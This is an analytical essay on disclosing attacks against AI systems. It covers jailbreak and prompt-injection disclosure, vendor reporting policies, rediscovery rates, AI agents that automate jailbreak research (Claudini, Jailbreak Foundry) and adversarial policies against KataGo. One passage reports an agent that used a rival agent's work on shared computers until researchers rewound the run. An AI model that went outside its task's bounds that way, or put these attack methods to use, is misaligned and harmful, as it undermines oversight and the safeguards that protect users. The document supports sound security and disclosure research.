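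Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues released the program that searches for jailbreaks, with its settings and instructions for running it. They withheld the full set of successful attacks, which they said they share only with the affected developers. Withholding the set protects targets from casual attackers for a while, but anyone with enough computing power can use the program to make a new one, and the program will remain useful after the withheld attacks go out of date.

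*ADVERSA* made a similar choice about release but told no vendor. Its author, Harry Owiredu-Ashley, reasoned that the jailbreaks relied on widely known ways of framing a request and revealed no new technical flaw. That is a fair reason not to impose an embargo, but a weaker reason not to send vendors the prompts. A developer may know that a kind of attack exists without knowing that its current model is vulnerable to it, and in the paper's tests four of 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Telling OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have taken three emails. The released materials include a language model trained to write attacks, so withholding the prompts protects less than it seems to.

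*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) came out while the researchers were still notifying vendors. It describes an attack on nine AI agents, programs that use tools such as email on a person's behalf. The attack succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product. The researchers are withholding their data and the details for each product until every vendor has had notice and a standard period for repairs. But the paper names the products and explains the general idea, which may be enough for a capable attacker, and some vendors may have learned of the weakness at the same time as the public.

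MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs standard tests of AI systems, gave a much fuller account of its choices in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran known jailbreaks against eight open-weight models and found that unsafe answers rose from 11% to 19%. They published an overall grade for each model. They also published results for each type of harm and each broad category of attack, combined across all the models. They withheld the prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks from publication, reserving them for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

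They withheld the prompts for two reasons. Publishing them would make misuse easier, and it would spoil the test, because developers could train on the prompts and score well without making their models more robust. The second reason would justify secrecy even if no attacker ever looked at the prompts.

Since nobody can take back a published result, the team treated each release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm, not the typical one. For every type of harm they considered:

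- how severe, widespread and reversible the damage could be;
- whether the content has any lawful use;
- whether attackers are short of information or of materials;
- how capable the likely attackers are.

The team therefore made different plans for two very sensitive subjects. For weapons that kill indiscriminately, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results combined across all models. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that separate results for each model would help the organisations that respond to it, so the team expects to publish them in future. It hasn't done so yet because it cannot give reliable margins of error, and a ranking that wrongly marked a model as easy to misuse could do harm.

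MLCommons took its attacks from existing papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined attacker could find much of the material. Keeping them secret mainly hides which attacks are worth trying. Revealing that would create what Bostrom called an attention hazard. Secrecy also makes the results harder to check, which matters because the automated judge that scored the answers still makes more errors than the team's target allows. Controlled access could solve this if the reviewers are independent, but the one review of the attack code that Maple and colleagues mention came from a member of the consortium.

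### Conference rules that ask for openness and care

Conferences complicate these choices because they want others to be able to check a paper. Under its 2026 rules, USENIX asked authors to share their artefacts, with some exceptions, and to justify publishing their work. An author can therefore satisfy the first requirement by releasing code and the second by withholding attacks, even if the code can produce them.

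Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues wrote one appendix on open science and another on ethics, which they aligned with the 2026 USENIX policy. The ethics appendix lists everyone the work might affect, from developers to the researchers themselves, and weighs the benefits against the harms. It does not discuss how much protection is left once the search program is public. A conference could ask researchers to address this by explaining what an attacker can do with the released artefacts that would not be possible with the paper alone.

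Lent and colleagues want researchers to release code where appropriate, because busy defenders have less time than attackers to rebuild an attack from a description. But researchers who decide their code is too dangerous to release should explain why, and ask themselves whether to publish the paper at all. Confidential review could ease this conflict, since a conference's reviewers can run an attack without the code being made public. Later researchers who want to build on the work would still have to ask for access.

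### How many researchers report what they find

Lent and colleagues also measured how often language-technology researchers follow the practices of computer security. They searched the field's main paper archive for terms such as "security" and "backdoor" and chose 80 relevant peer-reviewed papers, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. They read each one for a discussion of ethics or misuse, a statement that the authors had notified anyone, and a link to working code.

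Of the 80 papers, 41 did not discuss ethics, and none reported coordinated disclosure. Many also fell short on openness, since 36% came without usable code.

The count of zero papers mentioning disclosure looks worse than it is. The sample includes papers about defences, and many of the attacks targeted models the researchers had trained themselves or older open models such as BERT. Some teams may also have told a developer without mentioning it. But Google's BERT was still in heavy use, and the papers that attacked newer OpenAI models did not mention disclosure either. The sample also leaves out security conferences, where disclosure is an older custom. It is good evidence that language researchers did not routinely report disclosure, but weaker evidence of how often they privately warned anyone.

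There are exceptions outside the sample. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues found a way to steal part of a commercial language model by querying it. They told OpenAI and published after the company had responded and reduced the risk. The traditional steps suited this case well because OpenAI ran the service itself and could change it for every customer at once.

### What developers agree to receive

Researchers can't report a flaw properly if nobody will take the report. Piao and colleagues looked for the published flaw-reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, chosen from lists by the market-research firm Gartner. They searched company websites, search engines and the platforms that run bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). For 36% of the companies, they found no way to report a flaw. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the rest gave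 little more than an email address.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. These companies were much readier to accept some kinds of report than others:

| Type of weakness | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
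| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |

Companies welcome reports of flaws that most resemble ordinary software flaws or that threaten their own property. They are least willing to pay for jailbreaks, which are a large part of what researchers publish. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI said that such problems are not separate flaws that it can fix directly. These are sensible reasons not to pay a bounty, which rewards one repairable fault at a time, but they do not justify refusing the information. OpenAI and several other companies accept jailbreak reports through separate channels, without a reward.

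The study covers policies only up to August 2025, and a company may act on reports of problems that its policy doesn't mention. The maker of the coding tool Cursor had a policy that said nothing about AI, yet it patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. But a researcher can't tell from such a policy whether the company will act. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% committed the company to a response time, against 31% of the others. That commitment matters because some vendors have been slow. Piao and colleagues recount that when one team reported a weakness in several commercial language models, most of the providers did not fix it at the time.

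European law will require makers of digital products sold in the EU to have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy by December 2027, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. That should reduce the number of companies with no contact for reporting flaws, but it won't by itself persuade a company that a jailbreak is a flaw.

### Legal risk and safe harbour

A researcher who reports an attack also admits to carrying it out, perhaps in breach of the developer's terms of service. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), Kumar, Penney and colleagues examined the legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Courts at the time disagreed about how far the law reached, so the same test of a commercial model might be lawful in one part of the country and not in another. Kumar, Penney and colleagues expected the Supreme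 Court to read the law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*, as it did in 2021, and thought a narrow reading would be better for security.

In 2022 the US Justice Department reduced the legal risk to researchers by telling its prosecutors not to charge people for security research done in good faith. Lent and colleagues note that this is guidance and not law. It also does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. French law protects people who report in good faith, provided they report only to the national cybersecurity agency.

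For someone who studies a closed chatbot, losing their account may be a more immediate threat than legal action, since it ends the research. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed protections against both in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to take legal action against good-faith safety research, and a technical safe harbour would protect the researchers' accounts from suspension. Developers would lose little, because criminals don't identify themselves as researchers and follow the rules, but someone would have to decide who counts as acting in good faith.

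Promises of this kind are still uncommon. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of the rest, or roughly 54 of the 264 companies overall.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extended the proposal to the whole reporting process. It called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect those who report them, and a shared system to pass reports to every developer affected. The shared system would help most with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models, since one report could reach all of those companies. It would also hold many unfixed attacks, so it would need strong security.

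### Developers can stall, and attackers can wait

People who favour immediate publication object that coordinated disclosure lets the company with the most to lose control the timing. The company can question the report, ask for more time or say nothing. It may also ask the researcher to sign a confidentiality agreement. CERT/CC advises researchers to consider the legal effects before they report. VulnCheck refuses to join disclosure programmes that forbid publication and never extends its deadline.

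A firm deadline works well when a patch is possible. It works less well for learned models, because a developer can truthfully say after 90 days, and again after a year, that it is still working on the problem. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it is trying. It would help to set separate dates for publishing the warning and the method. Users would learn after, say, 60 days that the system has a weakness and how often it fails, whether or not the developer has done anything. The researchers and the developer could negotiate a later date for the prompts and code, which matter more to attackers than to most users.

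Advocates of restraint object that attackers still get the method in the end. Lent and colleagues cite a finding by the security firm Rapid7 that attackers had used more than half of the widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. The figure covers only widely exploited flaws, so it is weak evidence about the average flaw, but it shows how fast attackers can move when a flaw is worth using. In the illustrative model of the previous section, an embargo helps by raising f, the chance that the owner fixes the flaw in time. If no fix is possible, f barely rises, and the embargo mostly postpones the harm.

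Even without a fix, an embargo may still give the developer time to watch for the attack, switch off a risky feature or warn its largest customers. But if none of this has worked after 90 days, the developer is no better prepared than on the first day, so the end of the embargo is no reason to release the full method.

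## Whether attackers would find and use the attacks anyway

Anyone deciding whether to publish an attack has to estimate whether attackers would find it without the paper, and whether they would use it if they knew about it. Attackers may be able to find a flaw but never look for it, or may read about an attack but stay with an easier method.

The best measurements of unaided discovery come from ordinary software, where researchers have counted how often two parties find the same flaw.

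### How often a second party finds the same flaw

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the American research institute RAND studied a private group's collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-day flaws, meaning flaws with no public fix. The group gathered the exploits between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart estimated what share of such a stockpile other people would find and make public. The median was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year. When they treated all 14 years as one period, the share was 40%.

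Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher figures from the records of four software projects. Overall, 12.7% of more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of them serious, were reported by at least two separate parties. An earlier version of the paper had given a higher rate for Chrome. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, explained that many of the apparent second finds in Chrome's records came from Google's own automatic testing or from the same person reporting a flaw twice.

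| Study | Flaws | Share that somebody else also found |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | A private group's stockpile | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year, 40% in 14 years |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome (1,798 flaws) | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android (352 flaws) | 21.9% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL, a cryptography library (57 flaws) | 2 flaws |

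The two studies' results differ mostly because they measured different things. The RAND study covered flaws that specialists had found and kept to themselves. Ablon and Bogart suggest that these specialists look for different flaws from people who report their finds, and use different methods. Automatic testing, for instance, often turns up different flaws from those a person finds by hand. Herr and colleagues counted overlap among people who were all searching popular products for flaws to report, so one would expect a higher rate.

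The gap matters for embargoes. Fewer than one in a hundred of the RAND flaws became public through somebody else within 90 days, so a three-month embargo would have carried nearly no risk. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of second finds came within a month of the first report, which amounts to at least 6% of Chrome flaws and 13% of Android flaws. This early clustering is partly due to how second finds are recorded. Hardly anybody reports a flaw once it is public, so a second find six months later seldom enters the records.

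Neither study measured how often attackers find a flaw, which is the rate that matters for the argument about publishing. Both counted only second finders who made their discovery known. A criminal or an intelligence agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet would not appear, so the true overlap is higher than either figure. In *Zero Days Thousands Of Nights*, a conference talk on the research, Ablon said that comparing several private collections would be ideal. But many of the second finders were honest researchers, whose discoveries harmed nobody. The chance that an attacker finds a given flaw could therefore be higher or lower than the published rates.

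These figures still allow a rough estimate. In the illustrative model from the case for restraint, r was the chance that attackers find a flaw unaided. With the other values used there, publication was better only if the chance of a timely fix exceeded 1 − r. That threshold would be 0.94 with RAND's yearly rate and 0.78 with the Android rate. Software makers can often fix flaws in time that reliably, but the owner of a learned system with no known fix usually can't.

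Discoveries also arrive unevenly, which an average rate doesn't show. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it within days of each other. Even if a flaw has stayed hidden for years, a researcher can't safely conclude that it will stay hidden for another year.

### What happens once a flaw is public

*Studying Zero-Day Attacks* (2012) summarises research by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş into what attackers did. They had records of when harmless and malicious files reached 11 million computers around the world. They identified malicious files that exploited flaws now known to the public, then checked whether any had appeared before the flaws were disclosed. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, in attacks that lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks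 increased by up to 100,000 times.

This result supports both sides. Attackers had found all 18 flaws without help, and for most of a year they used them against people who had no warning. But even if a few attackers would find a flaw anyway, the thousands who join in after publication might not. The argument for publishing has to show that both groups would have found it, at least when most of the damage comes from the larger group.

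Publication alone has a smaller effect than the increase suggests. Five orders of magnitude was the largest rise, not the typical one. Makers also tend to release a patch when they disclose a flaw, and attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, so some of the later attacks would have happened without a published technical account. A thousand attempts against patched computers may also do less harm than one against an undefended target.

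More recent figures suggest that attackers often don't wait for publication. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*, a security company's round-up of other firms' numbers, cites VulnCheck's count of flaws with evidence of use by attackers. In 2025, 29% of these flaws showed signs of use on or before the day they were published, up from 24% in 2024. The first evidence for the other 71% came later, which fits the view that most attackers rely on publication. But evidence can surface long after an attack, so the share of early use is probably higher than 29%.

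Bilge and Dumitraş identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously known were used that early. The existing record had therefore missed more than half of the cases, even though these attacks left a recognisable file on somebody's computer. An altered photograph that fools a classifier leaves much less evidence.

### Attackers who guess

Earlier evidence suggested that attackers of machine-learning systems ignored the research. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) brought together academics and people who ran such systems professionally. They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, where "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

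They then asked a security company for data from its detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that thieves use to collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector, which used several image classifiers, analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and sent human analysts 9,174 that it could not classify confidently. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

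None of the 100 seemed to need a gradient. The phishers had blurred, cropped or stretched a logo, changed the style of the company's name, or left the name out. Such tricks are decades old as attacks on software that reads text in images, and some still worked.

This is good evidence that low-effort methods are common, but weaker evidence that nobody uses more demanding ones. The analysts' queue contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. An attack strong enough to make the detector confident of the wrong answer, like the one that took the thousand-pixel classifier from 92% to 8%, would never have reached the queue. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they could not be certain that none of the 100 pages came from a gradient method, because the only sure way to find out would be to ask the attacker. When they presented the work in February 2023, their answer to whether real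 attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

A second case suggests why attackers might not bother with adversarial attacks. Facebook's defence against spam had four layers. The first looked for automated behaviour, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual activity. Only the fourth examined a post's content, using the kind of neural network that researchers often attack. Someone with a perfect method for fooling that network would still have to get past the other three layers. Blocked spammers also could not tell which layer had stopped them, and the first layer was built to catch the repeated queries that many black-box attacks depend on.

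The third case was a 2021 contest to alter ten phishing pages so that they evaded seven detectors but still looked the same. Four teams succeeded completely. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed 320 queries, while the fourth-placed team used 9,982. The winners first planned to copy the detectors through queries, a method from the research literature. But the rules rewarded using fewer queries, and when they saw that a rival had used only a few hundred, they dropped the plan and relied on their knowledge of web pages instead. They finished on the 42nd and last day. The third-placed entrant, working alone, had a complete solution by day 12 with 608 queries. Counting queries, as research papers usually do, was therefore a misleading way to judge which attack took the least effort.

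Cost explains much of this. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, who said that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common pattern, not computing an adversarial example. If he is right, publishing a better way to follow the gradient saves criminals little money, but releasing a well-built program with the paper might save them a good deal.

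Later researchers have taken the point seriously but added little evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best, without computing gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies systems that watch networks for intruders, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to avoid detection. The claim was therefore still current in May 2026, but the citation doesn't show that anyone had checked it again.

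The same is not true of chatbots. Writing a jailbreak takes only a keyboard and some patience, and *Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) reports that hobbyists who share their work on forums are among the main producers. People outside research therefore do discover jailbreaks unaided. Jailbreaks are also easy to copy, since they are just text. One forum that Ackles and Whitson describe has about 37,000 visitors a week and 148 contributions. Far more people read the forum than contribute to it, though they may visit for many reasons.

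### What AI companies report

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reviews reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on people they caught misusing their products. These people mainly used language models to speed up what they already did, such as gathering information, writing and debugging malicious software, and composing phishing messages. They rarely used them for new kinds of attack.

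Happe and colleagues also describe a case in which somebody used an open-source program for running AI agents to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance without a human directing each step. This is only one incident, but unlike the general finding about old methods, it is direct evidence that attackers use public tools.

Offenders have also handed more of the work to AI. Anthropic wrote that language models "flatten the learning curve for malicious actors", and OpenAI noted in June 2025 that offenders were starting to explore using them to break into computers. By July 2026, according to Happe and colleagues, there was a first documented case of a language model carrying out an entire ransomware operation, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

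Nearly all of this evidence concerns attacks that people carry out with AI, usually on ordinary computers, rather than attacks on machine-learning systems. It is still relevant because it suggests that offenders prefer methods that already work and put their effort into using them more. Publishing a new attack may therefore do little immediate harm, since offenders who do well with old methods have little need of it. But the same preference means that once a method is public and easy to run, it can stay in use for years.

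Attackers who use only known methods may not have learned them from research papers. They could have picked them up from a forum, a commercial tool or a colleague. To establish that a paper caused an attack, an investigator would need more specific evidence, such as the paper's code on the attacker's machine or an unusual string copied from its appendix.

The largest gap is that reporters see only some of the attacks. A developer can monitor its own customers, but not somebody running an open model at home. Other investigators hear only about attacks that victims notice and report. Neither record is a fair sample, because defenders recognise some attacks more easily than others. Suppose offenders carry out 200 attacks, 100 copied from papers and 100 they devised themselves. Defenders have read the papers too, so they recognise 80 of the copied attacks but only 20 of the others. Copies would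 then make up 80% of the recorded attacks, although they were only half of all attacks.

The bias can also run the other way. An analyst can see a blurred logo but not a change of 0.01 to each pixel, so the record may leave out the attacks that rely most on published research. A report that offenders rarely use novel methods is therefore reliable about detected attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about careful attackers whom nobody has noticed.

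### Agents that build on published attacks

All the rediscovery estimates were made when people had much weaker tools for finding flaws. In April 2026, according to Happe and colleagues, Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos Preview could find thousands of zero-day flaws in major operating systems and browsers. When many people can run the same model over the same code, they should find the same flaws more often. Herr and colleagues noticed an early form of this in 2017. They counted a flaw as truly rediscovered even when both parties had found it with the same testing program, and pointed out that criminals are also more likely to have a widely available tool.

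AI agents can also devise attacks on machine-learning systems. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave agents 33 published white-box methods for attacking language models, the methods' test results, and a program that scored new methods. Each agent proposed a method, wrote the code, tested it and tried again, up to about a hundred times and mostly without human help. The agents designed general methods for finding attacks rather than writing jailbreaks themselves.

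The agents' methods beat every method in the library. Against an open-weight model that OpenAI built to filter harmful requests, their best method succeeded on 80% of test requests, compared with 48% for the best published method. Against a Meta model trained to resist prompt injection, a method the agents had developed on unrelated models succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best published method after careful tuning. Running the agents' method still required access to the Meta model's weights, so this was not transfer in the usual sense.

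The researchers then took most of the library away. They left two agents with a single well-known method and access to the internet. They measured success by a loss, a number that shows how far an attack falls short of its aim, so that lower is better:

| Starting point | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 published methods | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| One published method and the internet | 2.12 | 6.03 |

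For comparison, the strongest published method scored 3.78 at its ordinary settings and 1.70 after tuning. So even without the library, one agent improved on the ordinary version of that method, though not on the tuned one. It did so partly by finding another published method online. The other agent made little progress. At one point it found a rival agent's work on the shared computers and began to build on it, so the researchers had to stop and rewind the run.

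With the full library, the agents made most of their progress by combining parts of existing methods and adjusting the settings. They rarely came up with new ideas. *Claudini* treats these results as a lower bound on what agents can do, and stronger models have come out since.

*Claudini* defends releasing all the new methods and code by arguing that keeping such attacks quiet only helps "the attackers who would find them anyway". The results partly support this. Attackers can use the same agents, and two agents built on models from different companies arrived at the same underlying idea somewhat independently. But the agents did so well because researchers had already published 33 methods. Their discoveries depended partly on that earlier publication, so they can't show that attackers would have found the attacks if researchers had held back from the start.

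Researchers can't withdraw those methods, however, so the decision to publish a new attack depends on how it relates to them. If it mostly recombines published parts, an agent could probably produce something similar within days, and withholding it gains little time. Attackers are less likely to reach a new idea unaided, and publishing it gives every agent another part to combine with the rest. On this evidence, the argument that attackers would find an attack anyway is weakest for the papers that advance the field most.

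The experiment is limited evidence about attackers. All its methods need the target's weights, so they work against closed models only if the attack transfers. The researchers also supplied a computing cluster and a clear numerical score to improve. Someone attacking a closed service gets slower and vaguer feedback, and may lose the account before succeeding.

### From a paper to a working program

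Agents also make published papers easier to use. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a paper describing a jailbreak into a program that carries it out. One agent plans the program, a second writes it, and a third checks it against the plan. The researchers wanted to test models against new attacks without waiting weeks or months for engineers to program each one.

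The agents reproduced 30 published attacks, taking an average of 28 minutes each. On average, the rebuilt attacks succeeded almost exactly as often as the papers had reported, although individual results typically differed by 5.7 percentage points and by as much as 20. The agents could consult the original researchers' released code for 22 of the attacks, but had only the text of the paper for the other eight.

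Those eight matter most for decisions about publishing, because they bear on whether releasing a paper without its code is a useful compromise. In the illustrative model, withholding the code cut the chance that attackers would use an attack from 0.9 to 0.5, which lowered the required chance of a timely fix from 0.7 to 0.46. If an agent can rebuild the code in half an hour, the chance of use might fall only to 0.85, and the required chance of a timely fix only to 0.68. Withholding the code would then achieve almost nothing, and researchers who wanted to slow attackers down would have to leave details out of the paper itself.

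It would also extend the Goldilocks zone, the range of attackers whom a paper helps, to people who cannot program. They would still need to find the paper, run the agents and have some use for the result, but programming, the step that used to take the most skill, would no longer stop them.

Eight attacks are too few to settle the question, and jailbreaks are an easy case. Many consist largely of wording that the paper prints in full, so the agents have little to reconstruct. An adversarial policy that took 20 million steps to train is harder to recover from a description, because someone has to repeat the training in a similar environment, so withholding the trained policy may still slow people down. Fang and colleagues also measured what their own system could do, not what offenders have done with similar ones. Only incident records could show whether criminals are already turning papers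 into programs this way, and a rebuilt program may contain none of the original code that would let an investigator trace it.

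## Whether published attacks make systems safer

Researchers who publish attacks usually expect developers to respond by making their systems more robust, and expect this to reduce harm to people. Either expectation can be wrong. A developer may learn about an attack but be unable to stop it. If the developer does stop it, the people whom the system watches or judges may be worse off because they can no longer evade the system.

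### Training against the worst input

Adversarial training is the usual way to turn an attack into a defence. Goodfellow and colleagues' early version trained a network on altered images paired with the correct labels. Madry and colleagues (2018) put the idea in the general form that most later work follows:

min_θ average₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no entry of δ larger than ε

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and δ the attacker's change. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The part in square brackets is an attack, a search for the change within the limit that makes the loss largest. The outer part adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst-case losses. Training alternates between the two many thousands of times.

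The inner search takes one step for a linear classifier, but many small gradient steps for a deep network. With ten steps per weight update, training takes about eleven times as much computation. Training also can't correct a weakness that the search misses, so the defence depends on the strength of the attack used in the search. Publishing a stronger attack therefore gives every developer a better inner search, which is the most direct way for publication to improve robustness.

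Robustness can cost some ordinary accuracy, and the thousand-pixel classifier shows why. Suppose it has to tell two kinds of image apart. In the first kind, 900 of the pixels lie on average 0.008 from a midpoint, in whichever direction raises the score, and the other 100 lie 0.02 from it. In the second kind, the same pixels lean equally far the other way. Individual images vary randomly around these averages, with a standard deviation of 0.15 per pixel. If every weight has size 0.5, the average score for the first kind is

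900 × 0.008 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 3.6 + 1.0 = 4.6

An attacker who changes every pixel by 0.01 can lower the score by 5, which puts the average image on the wrong side of zero. Adversarial training would push the 900 weak weights to zero, because the attacker can remove more from the score through each of those pixels than the pixel adds on average. The other 100 pixels give an average score of 1.0, of which the attacker can remove only 0.5.

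| Pixels the classifier uses | Ordinary images labelled correctly | Attacked images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 97% | 43% |
| The 100 strong ones | 91% | 75% |

The numbers are invented, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras et al., 2019) gives essentially this explanation. The weak pixels contain real evidence, so a classifier that ignores them makes more mistakes when nobody is attacking it.

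Researchers have measured progress mostly on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, letting the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. In 2018, the adversarially trained classifier that held up best against attacks by Athalye and colleagues labelled 47% of the attacked photographs correctly. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their classifier labelled about 94% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with more than 99% for the best ordinary classifiers. They expected accuracy on attacked photographs to level off near 90%. People also reach only about 90%, because some of the altered photographs no longer look like what their labels say.

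That is a large improvement, and published attacks supplied both the training method and the test. But progress has been slow, even though researchers chose the problem for its simplicity. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness to small changes largely unsolved after a decade of work. They add that it was only a necessary condition for security, since few real attackers limit themselves to changes of 8 steps in 255.

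### A retrained runner

Researchers can also train a policy against an attacker. Gleave and colleagues tried this with the simulated runner that kept losing to a blocker lying on the ground. After training, that blocker beat the runner in only about 10% of games, but the runner had lost its ability to get past an ordinary blocker. A second runner, trained against both blockers, kept more of that ability, but the ordinary blocker still beat it in 57% of games, compared with just under half against the original runner.

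The researchers then used the same method to train new blockers against the retrained runners. The new blockers won at least as often as the first one had, but in a different way. The first had made the runner fall without touching it, whereas the new ones lay in its way and tripped it. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because retraining seemed to have protected the runner against being confused, and they proposed training it against a larger and more varied set of opponents. But the runner still lost, so anyone relying on it would have been no better off.

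In the one comparison that Casper and colleagues ran, training against white-box adversaries, which are better informed, gave no measurable advantage over training against black-box ones.

### Beating the best Go program

The runner had never been especially good at its game, so poor play might have explained its weakness. Go was a fairer test because the best programs play it far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

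Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download. KataGo uses a network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, and it searches possible continuations before it plays. Searching more positions makes it stronger. The attackers ran the network on positions they chose but did not use its weights or gradients.

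Their first adversarial policy led KataGo to pass its turn when computer scoring rules gave the attacker the win. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. Some Go players objected that this was a quirk of the scoring rules and not a real weakness. The researchers easily fixed the problem by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker then lost all of its next 1,000 games.

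The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched program, and it found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 97% of games. At ten million positions, which take a good home computer more than an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. It plays Go so badly, however, that amateurs beat it easily.

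People can learn the trick too. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how Kellin Pelrine, a team member and amateur Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat KataGo without computer help. Other players have since used it against several other top programs.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it heavily, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Publication gave people a method they had shown no sign of finding. It did little harm only because the attack's targets were programs that play a board game.

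### Repairing it

The first version of the paper, in November 2022, covered only the passing trick. Tseng, Tan and colleagues (2024) write in *Beyond the Board* that the team disclosed the ring attack in December 2022, and that KataGo's developers have retrained it against the attack ever since. The researchers gave their game records to David Wu, KataGo's creator, who spent hours selecting and editing positions by hand. KataGo learns by playing against itself, and from mid-December about one practice game in 1,250 began with a ring already under attack.

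By May 2023 the retrained program beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games without searching, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, and with enough search it won all 400. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the retrained program when that program searched 4,096 positions per move. The attacker had moved the ring from the corner of the board to the middle of one side.

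The retraining did increase the computation needed for the attack. The original attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Another 1,155 GPU-days of training brought its win rate back up to only 47%. Extending the trend by eye, Wang and colleagues guessed that a 90% win rate would need about 10,000 GPU-days. That is four or five times as much computation as the original attack used, which is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist but a minor one for a large company.

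Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was Wu's own, which they tested in two later versions of KataGo that had been retrained for about seven and twelve more months. For the second, they trained an attacker, retrained KataGo until it coped, then trained the attacker again, repeating this cycle nine times. The third used a different kind of network.

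In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post, Wu gave a probability of more than 70% to an explanation with two parts. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods and may lose track of a ring of stones. Rings are also so rare in ordinary play that the network had hardly any examples to learn from. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly.

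| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same version | 65,536 | 27% |
| The same version, against a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining, against the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
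| The same program, against an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| The same program and separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

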